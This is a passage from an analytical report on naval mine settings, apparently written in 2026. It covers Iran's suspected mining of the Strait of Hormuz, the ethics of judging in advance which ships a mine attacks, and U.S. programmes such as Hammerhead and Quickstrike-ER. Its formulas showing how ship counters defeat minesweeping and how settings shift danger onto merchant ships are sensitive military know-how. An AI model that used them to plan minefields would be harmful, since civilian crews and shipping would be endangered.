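Where a mine is laid usually matters more than any of its settings in determining which ships are at risk. The Strait of Hormuz has two shipping lanes, each two miles wide, with a two-mile buffer between them, according to The Indian Express, so a few mines can threaten most of the traffic. Schuler (2026) reported in *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says* that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the U.S. Navy, said in July that Iran aimed to force ships over to its own side. Iran could control ships near its coast and collect tolls from them.

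For a moored mine, planners also choose how deep the case floats. With a contact mine, this depth alone determines which ships are hit, according to their draught. A frigate that draws 7 metres and an empty tanker that draws 10 will pass over a case 12 metres down, but a laden supertanker that draws 20 will strike it. Iran's Maham-3, a moored influence mine, settles just below the keel depth of passing vessels, according to Sutton, so somebody must decide which vessels to set it for.

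A bottom mine's effect also depends on a ship's draught, though less sharply. The Maham-2, an Iranian bottom mine, carries a 320-kilogram charge, according to Sutton. Much of the strait is more than 45 metres deep, according to a 1984 CIA paper summarised by The Indian Express. At 45 metres, if the charge is equivalent to TNT, the shock-factor formula gives about 0.32 under the laden supertanker and 0.21 under the frigate. Off the Omani coast, where the CIA found depths of more than 200 metres, a bottom mine of this size would do almost nothing to a surface ship.

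Spacing determines how likely a ship is to meet a mine. Planners often work with the chance that the first ship to cross the field becomes a casualty, which American planners call the simple initial threat. For $N$ mines with damage width $W$, scattered at random across a lane of width $L$, the exact version of the earlier formula for a Captor barrier gives

$$T=1-\left(1-\frac{W}{L}\right)^{N}.$$

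For a lane 3,700 metres (two nautical miles) wide, an assumed $W$ of 100 metres and 12 mines, $T$ is 28 per cent. Laying more mines raises $T$ but uses up the stock and exposes the minelayers for longer. An exploding mine can also damage others laid too close to it.

### Sensitivity and target class

Planners choose the sensitivity and target class within limits that engineers set years earlier when they designed the sensors and wrote the firing rules. With a looser rule, a mine will fire at more of the intended ships but also at more unintended ones, as the example of the hundred ships showed.

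Sensitivity also affects how hard a field is to sweep. If a mine responds only to a strong signal, a minesweeper must tow its gear closer to the mine to set it off, and so needs more parallel runs to cover the lane. Low sensitivity also protects small boats, but it lets some quiet or well-degaussed warships through.

According to Sutton, the Maham-3 relies on low-frequency sound in its basic mode. It can also have a directional acoustic sensor and a magnetic fuze, which its designers meant mainly for submarines. Large merchant ships with slow propellers produce a lot of low-frequency sound, so a planner who leaves the mine in its basic mode in a commercial strait has in effect chosen to put tankers and container ships at risk.

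### Arming delay, sterilisation and remote control

An arming delay gives the laying crew time to get away and lets the mines become dangerous after the enemy has stopped looking for them. A minesweeper that crosses the field during the delay sets off no mines, so its crew may wrongly report the water clear. But other enemy ships can also cross safely until the delay ends, and circumstances may change before then.

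Iranian mines in the Gulf may have become live during a ceasefire. On 21 April President Trump extended a two-week ceasefire with Iran indefinitely. According to CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships* (2026), the Pentagon later displayed a graphic dating new Iranian mines to 23 April. Sutton says Iranian influence mines can have arming delays of several days. A mine laid that day with a five-day delay would have become live on 28 April, a week after the extension.

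Setting a mine's sterilisation time involves guessing how long the war will last. A mine laid on 12 March, when reports of Iranian mining were new, would have become inactive on 11 April with a 30-day life and on 8 September with a 180-day life. The shorter life would have removed most of the clearance problem that followed, unless the timer failed. But an enemy who knows that a field will expire in a month can wait, and a commander who wants a lasting barrier must send crews back to lay it again. Sutton mentions delays and counters for Iranian mines but no sterilisation.

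Remote control lets a commander postpone or reverse some of these decisions, but it uses some battery power and can be jammed. The U.S. Navy cancelled its project to develop remote control for Captor, and Sutton lists no remote control for any Iranian mine.

### Half the mines after five passes

Navies fit ship counters mainly to defeat minesweeping. Suppose a planner sets ten mines to counts of 1 to 10, so a mine set to 4 ignores three actuations and fires at the fourth. A sweeper crosses the field repeatedly, and each pass actuates every remaining mine.

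The first pass sets off one mine. After five passes, the mines with counts of 1 to 5 have exploded and the other five are still live. The sweeper needs ten passes to clear the field, but its crew does not know that ten is the highest count.

In general, if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to $c$ and each pass actuates each mine with probability $a$, the expected share still live after $k$ passes is

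$$1-\frac{ak}{c}\qquad (k\le c).$$

If sweep gear actuates 80 per cent of the mines on each pass, 60 per cent of the field survives five passes and 20 per cent survives ten.

The extra passes can add weeks to the work of clearing a channel. If the gear clears a path 100 metres wide, one sweeper needs 37 runs to cover a lane 3,700 metres wide and 20 nautical miles long. At 5 knots each run takes four hours, so the job takes about six days without a break. If every run must be made ten times, it takes about two months.

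Minehunting avoids this problem because crews or underwater drones look for mines and destroy them one at a time. In *Mine warfare and mind games* (Finley, Toropin and McHugh, 2026), Steven Wills, a former officer on an American minesweeper, compares hunting to pulling single weeds and sweeping to mowing the lawn. But hunters have to inspect every rock and oil drum that looks like a mine on sonar.

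The counter also weakens the minefield at first. With counts spread evenly from 1 to 10, only one mine in ten is ready to fire at the first ship, and the simple initial threat from the 12 mines in the earlier lane falls from 28 per cent to 3. Each mine can still hit only one ship, but the hits are spread over far more traffic. If ships cross the lane at random, one ship in 37 actuates a given mine, so a mine without a counter lasts for about 37 ships on average and one with a counter for about 200. A planner who must stop a landing tomorrow would choose low counts, while high or mixed counts suit one who wants to keep ships unsure for weeks whether a channel is safe.

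### Nine warships and a ferry

A ship counter records how many vessels have met the mine's firing criteria, but not what kind of vessels they were. A mine set to fire on the tenth may therefore let nine warships pass and then sink a ferry.

A ferry can set off the mine only if it meets the targeting criteria, so a tighter rule reduces the risk. The ship counter does not reduce it if ships arrive in random order, because the tenth actuation is then no more likely to come from a warship than the first.

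In wartime they often don't. Escorts and minesweepers tend to go first and merchant ships follow. Suppose three warships lead seven merchant ships over a mine that accepts any large hull. A mine with no counter hits the first warship. If the count is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, the chance that a merchant ship is the victim is seven in ten. The planner chose mixed counts to defeat minesweepers, but the same choice moved most of the danger from the warships to the ships they were protecting. (If those ships carry weapons for the enemy, the planner may welcome this.)

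A ship counter also runs down with traffic, not time. Before the war, about 138 vessels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz. In September, American forces were helping about 20 a day along the southern route, according to *U.S. Rejects Iran’s Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe* (Schuler, 2026). At that rate, a count that normal traffic would exhaust in a day would take a week. Fear of mines keeps ships away, so mines with counters stay dangerous for longer.

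### Evidence from the Strait of Hormuz

American news organisations had reported at least a dozen Iranian mines in the strait by 23 March, and open-source analysts identified them as Maham-3 and Maham-7 mines, according to Hilotin (2026) in *Iran's Hormuz trap*. Sutton describes ship counters as a general feature of Iranian influence mines, so these mines could have had them. No published account gives the settings of any mine in the strait.

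Whether Iran had laid any mines remained in dispute for months. One Iranian deputy foreign minister denied it. The Western Journal, a partisan outlet and a weak source, reported in *Iran Has No Idea Where It Planted Mines In Strait Of Hormuz* that another had admitted it in a television interview. In late April Finley and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether Iran had deployed any. *US Military Hasn’t Identified A Single Confirmed Mine In Strait Of Hormuz*, an unsigned repost of an NBC News story, says that American searches had confirmed none after three months of war. Caudle said in July that there was "no chance they're not there", but he would not explain how he knew.

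The best evidence came in late August, when unnamed American officials said that crews had removed more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane and that only 11 were real mines, according to Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026). The officials were on one side of the war, but a government trying to exaggerate the threat would probably have given a larger number. Iran therefore very probably laid some mines.

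The number of mines is harder to establish. In April a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran might have laid 20 or more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Clearing Strait of Hormuz of mines could take 6 months* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman then called the published account inaccurate. In June the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated about 80. The gap between 80 and 11 could mean the estimate was too high, some mines lay outside the main lane, or some had drifted, exploded or escaped detection.

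The next table applies the formula for the simple initial threat to these estimates, as if every mine lay in one lane. It again uses the 100-metre damage width.

| Mines in the lane | First ship's risk, no counters | First ship's risk, counts of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 3% |
| 20 | 42% | 5% |
| 80 | 89% | 19% |

With counters, the first ship would get through a field of even 80 mines four times out of five, so a few safe crossings are weak evidence that a lane is clear. Suppose there is an even chance that a stretch of water holds one mine, and that the mine is equally likely to be set to explode under any ship from the first to the tenth. If five ships pass directly over the spot safely, the chance of a live mine there falls only to one in three. After nine safe passes it is still one in eleven.

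This uncertainty makes a minefield easy to fake. Emma Salisbury, a naval scholar whom Finley and colleagues interviewed, said "you just have to make people believe that you've laid mines". She added that after any American sweep, Iran could claim some mines remained.

Both governments then behaved much as she predicted. On 25 August Trump announced that the U.S. Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's international waters. Two days later Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, claimed only that his forces had cleared the established shipping lanes. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, notes the difference and reports that the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, was still warning of drifting or uncharted mines. Harney (2026), in *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes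 Are Mine-Free*, reports that America's allies had doubted Trump's version.

Within days, American forces struck two launchers on an Iranian island, saying that crews there were preparing to fire mine-carrying rockets into the strait. The New York Times could not confirm this independently, according to Gulf News' *Iran’s rocket-launched mines could pose a new threat to shipping through Hormuz*. Gulf News describes the mines as small and free-floating, whereas Sutton thinks Iran's rockets probably carry bottom mines for water less than 30 metres deep. A free-floating mine would be worse for bystanders, because nobody controls where it drifts after it lands.

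In September Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the tanker El Gaia had struck a mine, but U.S. Central Command said an Iranian missile and later an Iranian drone had hit it. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reports that by November the Guards were claiming almost daily that ships had hit mines, and that naval experts doubted them. Central Command said it destroyed an unmanned Iranian boat on 29 November before it could lay mines, and that the main lanes remained clear (Shafaq News, *CENTCOM: US forces sink Iranian mine-laying drone boat*, 2026). Iran still maintained that the Strait of Hormuz was closed.

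No mine strike on a merchant ship in this war appears to have been independently confirmed. The mines have probably had most of their effect by influencing the decisions of captains and insurers, which the mines' settings affect only indirectly.

### The argument that people judge in advance

If a mine does hit a ship, a defender of such weapons can say that human judgment came earlier. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

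1. People fix the class of vessel, the area and the period in which the mine may fire.
2. The mine only applies their rule to the vessels that come along.
3. Whoever makes a rule and sets it running makes the decisions that follow from it.
4. So the decision to attack each vessel belongs to people.

Much of this is right. People make real decisions when they choose the settings, and they can make them carefully. Soldiers also carry out other kinds of attack without seeing each victim. Gunners who shell a road at night choose a place and a time but don't see who is on it when the shells land. American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every shot.

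The comparison with artillery is weakest on time. A shell lands within a minute or two, while a mine may wait for months, and the facts people based the rule on can change in that time.

Traffic is the easiest of these facts to get wrong. People choose the class, the area and the period, but the traffic determines which ships the rule catches. As the hundred-ship table showed, a mine that is nearly always right in one channel can be wrong most of the time in another. In Hormuz, traffic collapsed in the spring, and in May the U.S. Navy sent ships along a route farther from Iran. By September many of the ships crossing were merchant vessels under American guidance. A planner who set a mine in March could not have known which ships would pass over it in September. Planners can forecast traffic a few days ahead, so the first premise is sound for that long, but over six months it rests on a guess.

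Iran may at first have kept more control than the mines' settings alone allowed. In March, analysts thought the mines were in fixed positions, so Iran could guide approved ships around them, Hilotin reports. As long as Iran knew where the mines were, its people could still choose each day which ships to endanger by deciding whom to tell about the safe route. By April, American officials were saying that Iran had laid the mines haphazardly, might not have complete records and could not find them all, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran unable to locate all Strait of Hormuz mines, restricting shipping*. If the officials were right, no one could fully control which ships were endangered any longer.

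Misclassification shows that the second premise is ambiguous. The planner's rule is something like "attack warships", while the mine's rule is a set of limits on magnetism, sound and pressure. If a ferry falls within those limits, attacking it follows the mine's rule but breaks the planner's. A defender can reply that the planner knew the two rules differed and accepted the errors, but this works only if the planner knew roughly how often the mine would misclassify ships in that channel, which few tests could have established. Otherwise the planner accepted an unmeasured error rate, which involves much less judgment.

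A ceasefire casts doubt on the third premise. According to Axios' *Trump: Mines fully removed from Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Iran promised to remove its mines under a memorandum of understanding with the United States last summer, but the deal collapsed and Iran never removed them. If a mine laid in March had sunk a tanker while the memorandum was in force, Iran would have been responsible, since its forces had laid the mine and left it there. But it would be odd to say that Iran had decided to attack the tanker, because its leaders had by then agreed that no ship should be attacked that way.

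A commander who has told sentries to fire on any boat entering a harbour can cancel the order by telephone, and until then a sentry can notice that a boat is full of children. A mine without a communications link allows neither. The only ways to stop it early are to find it or destroy it, and the Pentagon told Congress in April that clearing the strait could take six months. A sterilisation timer partly makes up for this by making people decide in advance when the mine should become inert.

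The argument therefore explains who is responsible, but it describes human judgment accurately only to the extent that the settings allow for it. If a commander mines a channel that only enemy warships use, with no ship counter and a ten-day life, the decision in advance is nearly as good as one made on the day. If the mine is laid in a commercial strait with its counter set to ten and no limit on its life, the people who laid it have almost no idea which ship they are choosing. The Hormuz mines could have been close to either case, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing their settings.

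## Hammerhead, the successor to Captor

Hammerhead is the mine the U.S. Navy is buying to replace Captor. In 2019 the Navy intended to let people switch the mine on and off, or change its targeting criteria, while it was moored in deep water. It has not said publicly whether the mines it has since ordered can do this. By comparison, probably nobody could change the settings of the mines Iranian crews laid in the Strait of Hormuz once they were in the water.

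SAM Daily's *Hammerhead Program* (2021), which reprints the Navy's request for proposals from that January, gives the fullest official description. Hammerhead is a moored capsule for intermediate and deep water. Its sensors detect and classify submarines, and the capsule then releases a Mk 54, a lightweight torpedo that Navy ships and aircraft already use. Budget papers call the mine the Encapsulated Effector, where "effector" means the part of a weapon that does the damage.

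The Navy's concept divided the mine into modules for the capsule and torpedo, mooring, energy, sensors, signal processing and decisions, and communications. Seapower reported in 2019 that the modules were meant to let engineers add new technology later without designing a new mine.

### Hammerhead and Captor, part by part

| Part | Captor | Hammerhead |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Mk 46 Mod 4 | Mk 54, modified for underwater launch |
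| Laid by | Aircraft, ships, submarines | Uncrewed underwater vehicle (planned) |
| Depth | Disputed, 1,000 or 3,000 ft | "Intermediate to deep", no figure published |
| Detection range | About 1,000 m | Longer, no figure published |
| Classification | Stored acoustic signatures | Method not public |
| Control after laying | None | Planned in 2019, present status not public |

The most certain change is the new torpedo, the Mk 54, though it is only a partial improvement. It combines the sonar of the more expensive Mk 50 with the engine and warhead of the Mk 46, so it should search better than Captor's torpedo did but run about as far and as fast.

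This limits what the mine can gain from better sensors. The U.S. Navy promises "accurate targeting at increased range" in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). By the chase formula and figures given for Captor, the torpedo can catch a submarine moving away at 10 knots from up to about 5,700 metres behind, but one fleeing at 30 knots from only 2,400 metres. Detecting submarines several kilometres away therefore helps most when the crew does not notice the torpedo until it is close.

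Longer reach would still make a barrier sturdier. The Navy wants a minefield that stays effective as its mines fire, and every Captor that fired would have left a two-kilometre gap in an evenly spaced line. If each Hammerhead could reach 2,000 metres to either side, 50 of them evenly spaced across a 100-kilometre passage would cover every track twice, so one firing would open no gap. Two mines might then attack the same submarine, unless they had different settings or could signal to each other. The Navy has not published its solution. The same budget request includes underwater networking between mines, but for another weapon, the Clandestine Delivered Mine.

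An uncrewed vehicle would lay mines less visibly than a bomber and would not use up a submarine's torpedo space. The request for proposals calls for "overt or clandestine standoff delivery of multiple mines", and Military Periscope identifies the vehicle as the Orca, an extra-large uncrewed submarine. No crew would be there to report that a mine had landed in the wrong place.

The trade press has this the other way round. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026), surface ships and submarines lay Hammerhead today, and uncrewed vehicles may do so in future. The Navy's plan may have changed since 2021, but Hammerhead had not reached its production phase by the summer of 2026, so it is hard to believe that ships and submarines already lay it.

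### "Machine autonomy" and hostile submarines

The same article says Hammerhead has "machine autonomy" and onboard processing that determines whether a contact is hostile. Neither description appears in the Navy's notices, which say only that the mine can detect, classify and defeat submarines.

The phrase "machine autonomy" could also describe Captor, which detected, classified and attacked targets without human help. It doesn't mean machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The Navy's 2019 budget request and contract notices do not mention machine learning in Hammerhead. Engineers may still be using it, since it suits the task of sorting underwater sounds and the Navy would have reason to keep the method secret. A trained classifier would need recordings of the submarines it was meant to recognise, and recordings of an enemy's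 newest classes are the scarcest.

Better processing could help the mine recognise a particular class of submarine, but people would still have to decide which classes to treat as hostile, as with Captor.

### Can a person authorise, stop or recall an attack?

The best evidence on human control is the 2019 budget request, which describes remote control that can "activate/deactivate and/or change targeting parameters". This revives the aim of the project that the Navy cancelled in fiscal 1991. The commands apply to the mine's general state, and the request does not describe a person approving or refusing each launch.

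Hammerhead's finished design probably includes some kind of communications link, but the Navy has confirmed neither the link nor its range. The January 2021 request includes a communications module in the concept but omits it from a list of "minimum modular components". That omission means little, because the list also omits the sensors, without which the mine could not work. HigherGov's *Mine Development*, a commercial site's summary of the Navy's fiscal 2025 research request, mentions command and control for the Clandestine Delivered Mine but not for Hammerhead, though the summary is short and may simply have left this out. The 2026 article in Military & Aerospace Electronics does list a module that receives updates or transmits status.

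For an operator to authorise each attack, the mine would have to report a contact and wait for an answer, not just receive commands. There could be enough time for this, since a submarine detected 3,000 metres away and approaching at 10 knots takes nearly ten minutes to arrive. It would be harder to keep an operator or a relay within acoustic range for months and to prevent the mine's own transmissions from alerting the submarine.

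Once the torpedo has left the capsule, probably nobody can recall it. A submarine's crew can steer a heavyweight torpedo through a trailing wire, but the Mk 54 has no such wire. No public information suggests that its underwater-launch version has an acoustic receiver for a stop order.

Two other unknowns matter as much as the link itself: whether a Hammerhead that loses contact with its operators stays active or shuts down, and how secure it is against false commands, which might disarm the field or alter its targets. By 2019 the Navy was paying for cyber security analysis of the remote control. For fiscal 2020 it requested $180,000 for this and related technical support, out of $14.8 million for the mine.

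### From an urgent need to a first contract

The Navy began the programme in fiscal 2018, using technology from an earlier research project, the Advanced Undersea Weapon System. Congress cut $4 million from the fiscal 2019 budget because the start had been delayed.

In April 2020 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys the Navy's ships and weapons, held an online meeting for 16 companies interested in building Hammerhead. NAVSEA (2020) quoted the officer in charge, Rear Admiral Casey Moton, as saying of the fleet, "they want it today, they need it today". The Navy had put Hammerhead on two fast-track procurement routes. It expected to order up to 30 prototypes in fiscal 2021 and to receive versions fit for realistic use by the end of fiscal 2023, in September 2023. By the time it invited bids, it wanted five prototypes with options for up to 80 more, according to Janes.

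Two companies bid for the contract, and General Dynamics Mission Systems won. The Navy's award notice, reprinted in SAM Daily as *Hammerhead Program* (2021), dates the award to 30 September 2021. Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* gives 2022, probably because the company did not publicise the contract until March of that year (General Dynamics Mission Systems, 2022). The award notice gives the value as $275.6 million, which includes every option the Navy might later take up, while the Pentagon announced $92.9 million.

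### Orders and money

The first three rows below come from Pentagon announcements copied in HigherGov's contract record, *N0002421C6425*. The rows for the February 2026 order and the last order come from Military & Aerospace Electronics, the latter from its article *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*.

| Date | What the Navy bought | Value | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
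| September 2021 | Design, testing and prototypes | $92.9 million | September 2023 |
| April 2022 | More prototype design | $14.1 million | September 2023 |
| June 2024 | Hammerhead units | $20.7 million | June 2026 |
| February 2026 | Hammerhead "assets" | $21.5 million | January 2027 |
| Later in 2026, probably | 188 units, 8 sets of support equipment | $229.7 million | October 2028 |

The 2024 order was the first in this list that the Navy paid for from its weapons procurement budget instead of its research budget. General Dynamics Mission Systems (2024) announced the order that August but did not say how many mines it covered, and the number is not public.

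The list is incomplete. Its first four entries total about $149 million, but the Navy had committed $275 million under the contract by the end of January 2026, so it must have taken up other options or paid for changes that are not in these announcements. The latest order brings the total above $500 million.

That order comes to about $1.2 million a mine, including the support equipment. A Captor at the 1986 price of $377,000 would cost roughly $1.1 million in today's money, so Hammerhead looks only slightly more expensive. The comparison is loose because it is unclear whether either price includes the torpedo.

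An order of 188 mines suits a strait or the approaches to a few ports, but the Navy would need several more orders of that size for a barrier on the Cold War scale. If Hammerhead had the 1,000-metre reach and 56 per cent chance of a hit assumed for Captor, 188 mines laid at random across a 100-kilometre strait would have about an 88 per cent chance of hitting a crossing submarine. Across the 1,000 kilometres between Greenland and Scotland, the chance would be 19 per cent, or 34 per cent if Hammerhead reached twice as far.

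The Navy's mine budget has shifted from designing mines to buying them, although the figures rarely list Hammerhead separately. In 2019 the Navy requested $5.2 million to buy mines, all in the Quickstrike family. For fiscal 2026 it requested $179.4 million under the same budget line, which now also covers Hammerhead and the Clandestine Delivered Mine, according to HigherGov's *Maritime Mines*. Research funding for all mines peaked at $104.7 million in fiscal 2024, and the Navy then expected it to fall to about $54 million in fiscal 2027.

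### Missed dates and an unfinished design

The 2019 schedule allows a rough measure of the delay.

| Step | Planned in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contract award | April–June 2020 | 30 September 2021 |
| Contractor's tests | July–December 2022 | No public result |
| Navy's development tests | January–June 2023 | No public result |
| Realistic operational tests | April–September 2024 | No public result |
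| First operational capability | July–September 2024 | Not announced |

The contract came at least 15 months late. If every later step had slipped by the same amount, the first mines would have been ready for use around the end of 2025. But in a notice with replies due on 5 July 2026, the Navy said it needed another 42,000 hours of engineering from General Dynamics, about 20 people working for a year. Without those hours, according to NAVSEA's *Hammerhead Program Engineering Services Increase* (2026), work on a modified version called MOD 1 would halt and production could not begin. Hammerhead was by then nearly two years behind the 2019 plan. There was no public explanation of what MOD 1 changes.

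A design change this late could mean that tests exposed a fault. It could also be an improvement the Navy had postponed, since the 2019 plan already included later work on lethality and new kinds of target. NAVSEA calls the change a logical progression from the basic design, which fits the second explanation better, but the Navy would be unlikely to admit a fault in a contract notice.

The Navy also wants the technical data package, the drawings and specifications that another manufacturer would need to build the mine. Under the July notice it would receive "Government Purpose Rights" rather than ownership, so it could share the data with competing companies for government work while General Dynamics kept the commercial rights. Such a package typically lets the Navy bring in a new manufacturer or several at once, according to Defense Daily's *Navy To Increase Hammerhead Mine Orders*.

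For now the Navy depends on one supplier because it lacks the data package. In March 2026 it expected to have the package by the end of September, according to SamSearch's *Hammerhead Program* (2026), a copy of another NAVSEA notice. But it still planned to buy more mines from General Dynamics without competition, because the fleet needed them in fiscal 2027 and no other company could deliver in time. By July the package was unfinished, and the Navy estimated that opening the engineering work to competitors would cause a two-year delay.

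Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. The smaller order, placed in February, is due within that year, in January 2027, but work on the 188 mines runs until October 2028, a year after fiscal 2027 ends. Some of those mines may arrive earlier, though the Navy has published no delivery schedule.

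## Quickstrike-ER and mines that travel to their position

The Navy plans to have an uncrewed submarine carry Hammerhead to the position where it will wait. This trip involves no target. Hammerhead's torpedo may later leave that position to attack a vessel that the mine has already classified. Quickstrike-ER, the Mk 67 and the Mk 68 travel only to their positions, where they lie on the seabed and explode.

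Writers blur the difference by calling both kinds of movement autonomous. Lundquist, in *Medusa & Hammerhead to Modernize Underwater Mining*, describes Hammerhead as "fully autonomous", like Medusa, a small uncrewed submarine that lays mines. Medusa steers itself to a point that people have picked and leaves its mine there. Only Hammerhead's autonomy affects who gets hit, because its electronics determine which passing vessel to attack.

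### From bomb to gliding mine

The Mk 62 Quickstrike is a 500-pound bomb converted the same way as the Mk 63 described earlier, while the 2,000-pound Mk 65 has its own thin-walled case. Swart and Truver (2026) point out in *American Naval Mines Can Be Decisive Against Iran* that an aircraft carrier needs no special magazine for the converted bombs, because its crew can fit the conversion kits to bombs already on board.

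An unguided mine just falls, so the aircraft has to fly low to place it accurately, an Air Force test officer explained in Naval Today's *US Navy, Air Force test new shallow-water mine tech during Valiant Shield*. Crews also had to fly along the line of the minefield because they released the mines at intervals. According to Business Insider's *A B-52 bomber shows how it can lay a devastating minefield*, aircraft laid mines low and slowly in both Vietnam and the Gulf War. Flying this way led to the loss of one of the four Navy A-6Es that mined the approaches to Umm Qasr in 1991.

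Quickstrike-ER (for "extended range") has a Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) kit, a tail section with a satellite navigation receiver and movable fins. It also has wings and a battery section (Peak, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Tests Quickstrike-ER Naval Mine from B-52 Bomber*). The crew releases the weapon at high altitude, and the fins steer it to stored coordinates on the sea surface. It then sinks and becomes an ordinary bottom mine.

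A weapon without an engine can glide roughly

$$d\approx G\left(h+\frac{v^2}{2g}\right),$$

where $h$ is the release height, $v$ the release speed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $G$ the glide ratio, the distance flown for each unit of height lost. From 40,000 feet (12.2 kilometres) and 225 metres a second, a range of 40 miles needs a glide ratio of about 4, which is reasonable for a bomb with small wings.

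Swart and Truver give the 2,000-pound version a range of 300 nautical miles. An unpowered bomb could not glide that far, because it would need a glide ratio of about 38, similar to that of a good sailplane. The figure may refer to a version with an engine. Budget text on HigherGov mentions adding "powered and glide flight gear" to Quickstrike mines, and Boeing, which makes the JDAM, has promoted a jet-powered JDAM with about that range. No public account describes a test of a powered Quickstrike.

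### Five tests and one measured distance

The table draws on Business Insider for 2014, TWZ's *B-52 Tested 2000lb Quickstrike-ER Winged Standoff Naval Mines During Valiant Shield* for 2016 and 2018, Peak for 2019, and Heflin, in *53rd Wing B-52 executes long-range mine test*, for 2023. Valiant Shield is a recurring American exercise in the western Pacific.

| Date | Place | Aircraft | Mine | Distance |
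|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Valiant Shield | B-52H | 500 lb | Claimed range over 40 miles |
| 2016 | Valiant Shield | Navy Hornets | 500 lb, inert | Not given |
| September 2018 | Valiant Shield | B-52 | 2,000 lb | Claimed range nearly 50 miles |
| 30 May 2019 | Hawaii | B-52 | Four of 2,000 lb, inert | Not given |
| March 2023 | Off Kauai, Hawaii | B-52H | 2,000 lb, inert | Over 40 miles |

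Only the 2023 account gives a distance for the test itself. The officer in charge of that test praised the weapon's "incredible accuracy" but gave no figure. The Air Force lists an ordinary JDAM's accuracy as about 5 metres with satellite navigation and 30 metres without it. The 30-metre figure applies only to flights of up to 100 seconds. A 40-mile glide at 200 metres a second takes more than five minutes, so an enemy who jammed the satellite signal early could make the mine miss by much more.

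Progress has been slow for a project that began as a Joint Emergent Operational Need, the Pentagon's label for an urgent request from a commander. Peak described the 2019 drop as the project's final demonstration, but another followed four years later. Roman (2025), in *NSWC PCD accelerates Naval mine warfare capabilities with new Quickstrike Extended Range*, reports that testing in fiscal 2025 succeeded. The Navy still had to finish flight certification, final flight tests and the first training of sailors in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. It does not appear to have announced that the mine is ready for use.

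### What gliding changed

A bomber flying straight over a harbour at 400 knots spends nearly five minutes within range of air defences that reach 30 kilometres out. A bomber that releases its mines from 40 miles (64 kilometres) away stays out of range. It can also release its whole load in one pass, because each mine steers to its own point. The Air Force is seeking certification for 12 mines on a B-52H.

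The best argument for adding an engine is that a range of forty miles does not keep the bomber out of reach of every enemy's missiles. The longest-ranged Russian and Chinese anti-aircraft missiles reach 200 kilometres or more, and a B-52 at high altitude is easy to detect on radar.

Precise placement also reduces the number of mines needed, though mostly in dense fields. In the 3,700-metre-wide lane used earlier, with mines that each cover 100 metres, one B-52 load of 12 mines has a 32 per cent chance of threatening the first ship if their coverage does not overlap, against 28 per cent if they land at random. But 37 evenly spaced mines (four bomber loads) cover the whole lane, while it takes 110 random ones (ten loads) to reach 95 per cent. Real unguided drops did better than random, so the true saving is smaller.

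### Mk 67, Mk 68 and Medusa

An aircraft alerts the enemy even from 40 miles away. Submarines can lay mines without giving that warning, and the Mk 67 Submarine Launched Mobile Mine lets them do it from a distance. It is an old Mk 37 torpedo body with a different warhead and a target detection device. The submarine fires it from a torpedo tube, and an electric motor drives it along a preset course for up to about eight miles, according to published accounts. Then it stops and sinks, much like China's EM-56. This lets a submarine mine harbours that are too shallow or too well guarded for it to enter. The U.S. Navy dates the mine's first deployment to 1987, though some publications give 1983.

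According to Swart and Truver, only a handful of Mk 67 mines remain, and only the ageing Los Angeles-class submarines can launch them. The Navy is taking the mines' warheads for the Mk 68 Clandestine Delivered Mine.

The Mk 68 is a bottom mine for shallow water, and public descriptions don't mention an engine. An uncrewed submarine or a surface vessel carries it to its position and drops it. The intended carrier is an extra-large uncrewed submarine such as Orca. The Orca project began more than a decade ago with an urgent request for a minelaying vehicle, according to Naval News' *General Dynamics Testing MEDUSA Submarine Launched Mine Warfare Drone*.

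In May 2025 the Navy still listed the Mk 68 as in development, but its fiscal 2026 budget included money to buy the Mod 1 version. HigherGov's summary of that budget says Mod 1 has better security and the programmable Mk 71 detection device, while a later Mod 2 will have a new explosive. In its fiscal 2020 request, the Navy also planned remote command and control for the Mk 68, partly to make minefields safer once laid. The 2026 summary does not mention remote control for Mod 1. It does include "Multi-Mission Buoys" without explaining their purpose. They could be meant to relay radio messages as sound to mines on the seabed, but that is speculation.

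Medusa, an expendable underwater vehicle launched from a submarine's torpedo tube, would extend the submarine's reach by carrying a mine to a distant point. General Dynamics Mission Systems, which also makes Hammerhead, based it on its existing Bluefin-21 underwater vehicle. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Awards MEDUSA Contract to Advance Innovative Unmanned Technology* (2024) announced the contract in October 2024. Lundquist gives its value as $15.9 million, with options that could raise it to $58.1 million by 2032.

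Naval News reports that a Medusa prototype had completed trials off Massachusetts by early 2026, and the company is due to deliver four to the Navy. Hannam (2026), in *U.S. Navy Awards $14.3 Million Modification for MEDUSA Prototype Systems*, reports another $14.3 million in August for prototypes, software and shore equipment, with work running to July 2028. HigherGov's *Small and Medium Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* lists a design review and an explosives safety review among the steps still ahead in the 2026 budget. Submarines are therefore unlikely to carry Medusa routinely before 2028. Its range and the type of mine it will carry are not public.

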